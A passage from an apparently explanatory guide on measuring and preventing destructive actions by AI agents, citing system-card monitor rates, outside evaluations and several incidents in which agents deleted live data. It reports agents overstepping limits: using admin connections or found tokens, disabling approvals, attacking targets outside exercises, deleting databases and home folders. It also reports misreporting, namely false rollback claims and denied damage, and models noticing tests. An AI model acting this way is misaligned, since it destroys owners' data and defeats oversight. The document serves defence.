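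Astra also did better in the simulation of employees' programming sessions. In 54,218 matched tasks, the monitor flagged Astra 34 times (0.063%) and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times (0.135%) at level 3 or above. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 0.01% in the GPT-5.5 card, partly because OpenAI had since increased the number of categories it tracks from six to 11.

In two of the flagged cases, Astra bypassed or removed safeguards. In one, the user wanted fake accounts added to a test system. The normal method didn't allow this, so Astra used an administrator's connection to write them directly to the database. In the other, Astra set up an hourly helper to repair failing code checks, gave it every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions. An agent that can change its own approval settings can undo the shop's whole policy in one step, so those settings should be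 stored where the agent can't change them.

### When the model suspects a test

A low rate in a test is weaker evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested. In 9.6% of the simulated programming sessions, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records. When OpenAI excluded sessions in which either model had mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. The sessions with these mentions therefore don't explain the improvement, but a model could also detect a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

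Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found such remarks in 41.1% of its samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of these remarks, and because it had only three days, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weren't substantial evidence in either direction.

In another outside test, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Every tool reply was simulated. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in two of 500. The institute doesn't yet know how much Astra's suspicion that the setting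 was simulated affected its actions. The difference still suggests that the shop should state its limits outright rather than leave the agent to infer them, though the two remaining cases show that an explicit ban can fail.

### How small rates add up

If each task has the same chance p of a serious unwanted action, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one such action in n tasks is

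1 − (1 − p)^n.

The rates from OpenAI's simulation give the following results.

| Number of tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol (p = 0.135%) | GPT-6 Astra (p = 0.063%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| 100 | 13% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 47% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |

A shop that gave its agent 200 tasks a day could expect a serious incident about every four days with GPT-5.6 Sol and every eight days with Astra. Halving the number of incidents is well worthwhile, but the shop would still need to be able to recover from one with either model.

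The shop's real rate could be quite different. The simulation covers programming work at OpenAI, and each "task" in it is one continuation of a conversation, which may include many tool calls. Level 3 also includes disclosures and the misuse of passwords, so only some of the flags are for destroyed data. Real tasks also vary in risk. An agent that only answers questions about deliveries may never need to delete anything, while one that clears out old records every night could delete the wrong data each time it runs.

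Risk may also grow as an agent works. OpenAI tested this with dots, its always-on agents that run on Astra. Each dot received a series of related tasks in which its permissions often changed without the user saying so. With seven tasks in a series, 8.6% of runs contained a moderate violation, such as an unrequested edit to a shared document. With 12 tasks, 19.7% did. None of the runs contained a severe violation. If every task had carried the same independent risk, the 12-task figure would have been about 14%. The gap could be chance, or the agent may be losing track of its limits as tasks accumulate. The shop can guard against that by starting a new session for each customer.

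A score of 0.0% doesn't mean that the true rate is zero either. If an agent does no damage in n independent trials, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n, because at that rate n trials would pass without damage about 5% of the time. If the shop's agent performed 300 clean-ups on a copy of its database and did no damage, the shop could be fairly confident that the rate was below 1% for clean-ups of that kind. To be as confident that the rate was below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 trials without damage, and it would have to start again whenever the developer changed the model.

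The shop can use such scores to choose between models and estimate how many mistakes it will have to repair. But the scores can't show that a particular call is harmless, so even an excellent score doesn't justify letting the agent delete the only copy of the orders table.

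## Accidents in which agents destroyed data

Agents that rarely make serious mistakes still cause accidents once enough people use them. Since 2025, several owners have described how an agent deleted their live data, in enough detail to work out which safeguards would have helped.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with the programming agent of Replit, a platform for writing and running software. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the code, and had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. But the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had credentials for the production database, which the live application used. The agent deleted that database, as Replit's chief executive confirmed. *SNARE* (2026), a paper on overeager agents, cites the AI Incident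 Database, a public collection of reports, for the loss of 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 of companies.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Replit's own rollback nevertheless restored the data, according to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026). An owner who believed the agent might have given up on recovering the data.

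Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested one explanation for the deletion, that the agent's development work shared a database with the live site. They built an offline project under a code freeze, with a bug to fix and tests that used the production database. In a second copy, the tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the production rows in about half of their sessions with the first copy and in none of 15 sessions with the second.

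This is good evidence that a shared database is dangerous, even with newer models. It's weaker evidence about what happened at SaaStr, because the researchers couldn't see Replit's logs and had to fill in details that the reports left out.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers courses in data engineering. In a post published in March, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he describes how Claude Code deleted its course platform on the evening of February 26. He managed the platform with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud services from a written description. Terraform keeps a list of what it has created, called a state file. The accident went as follows:

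1. Grigorev wanted to host a second website. Claude Code advised him to keep it separate, but he added it to the same Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
2. He had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore found no record of the existing services and began creating everything again. He noticed and stopped it partway.
3. He asked the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it, for comparison.
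4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent announced that it would run "terraform destroy", since removing the duplicates through Terraform would be cleaner. That seemed logical to him, so he let it go ahead.

The command removed the database, the network, the servers and the automatic snapshots, which Grigorev had expected to survive. The database held two and a half years of students' work, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He now pays about 10% more for his cloud services because he upgraded his support plan that night to get a faster answer.

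Fortune (2026) traced the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion was possible only because the agent also had permission to destroy the live platform and the owner accepted its plan without seeing what the command would remove.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened on Friday, April 24. An agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It found a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk.

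To do this it needed a token, a kind of password for programs, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete volumes at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The agent sent a single request, a GraphQL change sent by POST, and Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held PocketOS's production data and the backups that PocketOS could reach. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

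Crane's newest remaining backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. On Monday, April 27, he announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

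Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account. Anyone who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the older API that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, even for customers who had not set up backups. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions.

PocketOS was fortunate that these backups existed and that Railway used them. Another customer lost a volume on April 13, eleven days before Crane, and asked for any copy of it in a Railway forum thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026). An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. A provider's private backup is therefore a poor substitute for one the customer controls.

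### GPT-5.6, July 2026

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on July 9. The next day the investor Matt Shumer reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted most of the files on his Mac. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, he was running Codex in a mode that gave it a lot of autonomy, and a subagent doing a clean-up ran the command "rm -rf" on his home directory, the folder that holds a user's own files. The command deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation or moving anything to the trash.

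eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes similar complaints from two other developers. Joey Kudish said that the model finished his task correctly, then began a clean-up he hadn't requested and passed a wrong path to a subagent, which started deleting his home directory. He recovered from backups. Bruno Lemos said that the model had damaged a production database. In his screenshot, the agent wrote that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", which emptied the tables.

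On July 16, Willison (2026) quoted an explanation from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI. OpenAI had investigated a handful of reports and found that the deletions were most common when users gave Codex full access and ran it with neither the sandbox nor Auto-review. The model would try to change HOME, the setting that stores the home directory's location, to point to a temporary folder. It would then delete the real home directory by mistake.

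A shell command can easily delete the wrong files because the shell replaces some short names with full locations. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, recounts a case in which Claude Code accidentally created a folder named "~". When it later tried to delete the folder, the shell interpreted "~" as the usual abbreviation for the home directory. A host application can prevent such mistakes by working out the full location first and refusing to delete anything outside the project.

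Sottiaux's explanation fits what happened to Shumer and Kudish, but it doesn't account for what happened to Lemos's database. If the agent's message to Lemos was accurate, his accident was closer to the scenario that Wang and colleagues based on the Replit reports, in which running the tests destroys live data.

According to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, OpenAI later addressed the home directory problem and destructive behaviour more generally by telling Codex not to reuse such settings, tightening the automatic checks on risky deletion commands and adding training against destructive actions.

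### Cases from autumn 2026

More recent reports are harder to assess. In October, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a reality show, *The Challenge Sverige*, weeks before its premiere on November 22. According to *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026), the newspaper's sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to its server. The channel, TV4, postponed the show to the next year. The raw footage survived, but the production team had to edit the whole season again.

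TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, blamed human error and a backup that hadn't worked, and said that no agent had acted independently. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported this as a denial, but Landymore pointed out that it doesn't quite rule out AI involvement. Wang and colleagues checked the story against its sources and classed it as contradicted. The failed backup is the only detail TV4 volunteered, and it would have mattered equally whether a person or an agent deleted the files.

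Two reports from September also rest on weak evidence. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* describes a developer who said Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, but the source is a Reddit post that has since disappeared. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user reported that everything in a friend's Documents folder had vanished on the day the friend first used Codex. The session's log shows a sandbox limited to one subfolder and no command to move or delete the rest, so the cause is unknown.

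Soon after Anthropic launched its general-purpose agent Claude Cowork in January 2026, the investor Nick Davidov asked it to tidy his wife's desktop and gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. Docker reports that Cowork deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, at least 15,000 files.

### What a confession is worth

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. Crane presents this as "the agent on the record, in writing". But a language model asked to explain an error writes a plausible explanation from the text in its context, which here included its rules, the command and an angry question. It would probably have written a similar apology whatever had led it to run the command.

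The text shows that the rules were available to the model when it wrote the reply, since it quoted one. It can also help in deciding what to check, such as whether staging and production shared a volume. The request itself, the token's permissions and Railway's description of how its system handled the request are better evidence of the cause, because the agent didn't write them afterwards. The same caution applies to the message in Lemos's screenshot, which a log of the test run could confirm or refute.

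Agents' reports on their own damage are unreliable in experiments too. Kaya and colleagues ran small models on a simulated shop's databases. In at least 20% of the trials in which an agent did damage, the agent left no usable account of the damage, usually because it reached its step limit before it could report. In at least 4% of the reports they did write, agents missed or denied the change. Larger models may do better, but a shop should use its database log to find out what an agent changed.

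### Which safeguards would have helped

The table shows how five safeguards might have changed the six best-documented accidents. "Prevented" means the data would have stayed in place, and "shortened" means the owner would have recovered it sooner. All the entries are inferences from the accounts above, and no investigation has confirmed them.

| Accident | Read-only credentials | Idempotency keys | Snapshots beyond the agent's reach | Delayed deletion | Approval |
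|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Prevented | No difference | No difference, since the rollback worked | Shortened at most | Prevented, if software had enforced it |
| DataTalks.Club | Prevented, though the agent couldn't have done its task | No difference | Shortened | Shortened | Prevented only if the request had listed the database |
| PocketOS | No difference, unless the token it found was also read-only | No difference | Shortened | Shortened | Prevented, if someone had read the request |
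| Shumer's home directory | Prevented, if the limit covered that folder | No difference | Shortened | Shortened, if it covered shell commands | Prevented, if someone had noticed the path |
| Lemos's database | Prevented | No difference | Shortened | No difference, if it covered only whole databases | Uncertain, since "run the tests" looks harmless |
| *The Challenge Sverige* | Prevented, if an agent did it | No difference | Shortened, whoever did it | Shortened, whoever did it | Prevented, if an agent did it and someone had refused |

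Idempotency keys would have stopped none of these losses, because in each accident the first deletion was the harmful one.

Snapshots would have helped in most of the cases, but only if the agent couldn't delete them. Grigorev and Crane both had backups, but in each case the operation that deleted the data also deleted the backups. If Crane had kept a daily copy with another company, he would have lost at most a day of bookings and could have restored the rest that Friday. Grigorev now keeps copies that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, a program builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query on it, so he will find out quickly if the backups stop working.

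Delayed deletion has to cover every route to the data. Railway already delayed some deletions by 48 hours when the agent deleted PocketOS's volume, but not those made through the interface that the agent used.

Whether Grigorev would have approved the deletion depends on what the request showed him. He knew that the agent was about to run "terraform destroy" and let it, because he thought the command would remove only duplicates. Terraform normally lists what it will destroy and waits for confirmation, but the agent ran it with automatic approval. If he had seen the production database in that list, he would surely have stopped the command.

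Two of the studies measured some of these safeguards. Kaya and colleagues used scripts, without a model, to make 22 typical mistakes on four kinds of database. A minimum backup built from each vendor's instructions reversed every loss of the protected rows. They also tested live agents on accounts with reduced permissions, which on most systems could delete rows but not tables. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, these accounts barely changed the loss of original rows and mainly protected a backup copy in the same database. An account that can't drop tables but can still delete rows is therefore unlikely to protect the shop's orders as well as a read-only account would.

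The same experiments included a version of the PocketOS problem. The researchers had left an administrator's password in an application table. Agents with reduced permissions read and used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had denied one of their requests. Such use was rare, but few of the agents came across the password. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, saw it in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them.

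Wang and colleagues recreated 96 reported incidents of many kinds and ran five current models on them. The models caused no harm when the user had to confirm their actions. A busy person would prevent less harm, judging by how many dangerous commands the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved.

They also added a warning after each tool result. When the warning named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would drop the production database, harm fell for all five models, and to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the harm remained when the warning repeated a rule, which fits the experience of Lemkin and Crane, whose agents already had rules. But someone has to know about a hazard to write a warning that names it, and an owner who knows that the tests use the live database can simply point the tests at a different database.

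### Who was to blame

Owners drew very different conclusions from these accidents. Grigorev wrote that the accident "was my fault", because he had delegated commands he should have run himself and had never fully tested his backups. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he argued that limiting what an agent can reach matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

Crane mainly blamed Cursor and Railway, whose products he used. He argued that Cursor had advertised guardrails that didn't work, and that Railway should have required a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. He also objected that Railway stored backups with the data and that every token had full permissions. Railway answered that tokens with narrower permissions existed, but conceded that the steps for creating a token hadn't made the choice obvious. It also attributed the deletion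 to the agent misinterpreting its task. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. One of its readers asked why anyone would give an agent permission to delete a volume, but Crane hadn't known that he had given the agent that permission.

OpenAI accepted more responsibility for the model. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, it called the deletions an "honest mistake" and stressed that the users had turned off its protections, but also said that such deletions shouldn't happen even then. OpenAI's system card had already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than its predecessor.

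In the PocketOS case, the volume would have survived if Crane hadn't stored the token where the agent could read it, if the agent had asked before using it, or if Railway had delayed the deletion. Crane's complaint about the agent is fair, since nobody had asked it to delete anything. Still, a customer can't change how a model behaves but can move a token or copy a database immediately. Kaya and colleagues observe that in the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS accidents, instructions failed to stop the agent, and the data was recovered from a layer the agent couldn't reach.

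### Why the reports give no rate

Several groups have collected reports of accidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has 487 records and separates events that harmed someone from demonstrations that harm was possible. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) analysed 547 reported failures of programming agents and found data loss in 31.1% of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent had carried on as if nothing were wrong.

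These percentages describe the reports, and say nothing about how often an agent deletes data. To estimate that, someone would need to know how many tasks agents carried out and what share of accidents people reported:

accidents per task = reported accidents / (share reported × number of tasks)

Suppose agents carry out 100 million tasks in a month and owners report 50 deletions. The deletion rate is one in a million tasks if owners report half of all deletions, but one in 2,000 if they report only one in a thousand. Nobody can tell from the collections which rate is right.

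The share of accidents that people report also varies. People are more likely to report a lost database than a lost draft, so it's unsurprising that *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* rated nearly 60% of its reports as high or critical in severity. Publicity also affects reporting, and Shumer's post, which had millions of views, may have encouraged other GPT-5.6 users to come forward. A cluster of reports about one model is a reason to investigate it, but doesn't show that it deletes more data than its competitors. Some losses may also go unreported because the owner hasn't noticed them yet.

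Some reports are also wrong. Wang and colleagues checked 253 reports against the most detailed sources they could find. They confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected details in 76, usually a number, a date or a model's name. They found that two conflicted with the sources, and they could not confirm the other seven.

The researchers' own experiments don't give a rate for ordinary use either, because they set up every run so that the agent would encounter the hazard. Under those conditions, the five models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs. How often the shop's agent would encounter such a hazard depends on the shop. Of the 72 incidents in the researchers' collection that did real harm, 62 involved no attacker, only an ordinary hazard such as a test that uses the live database. The shop can look for these hazards before its agent encounters them, and it can calculate its own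 rate of mistakes because it knows how many tasks it has given the agent.
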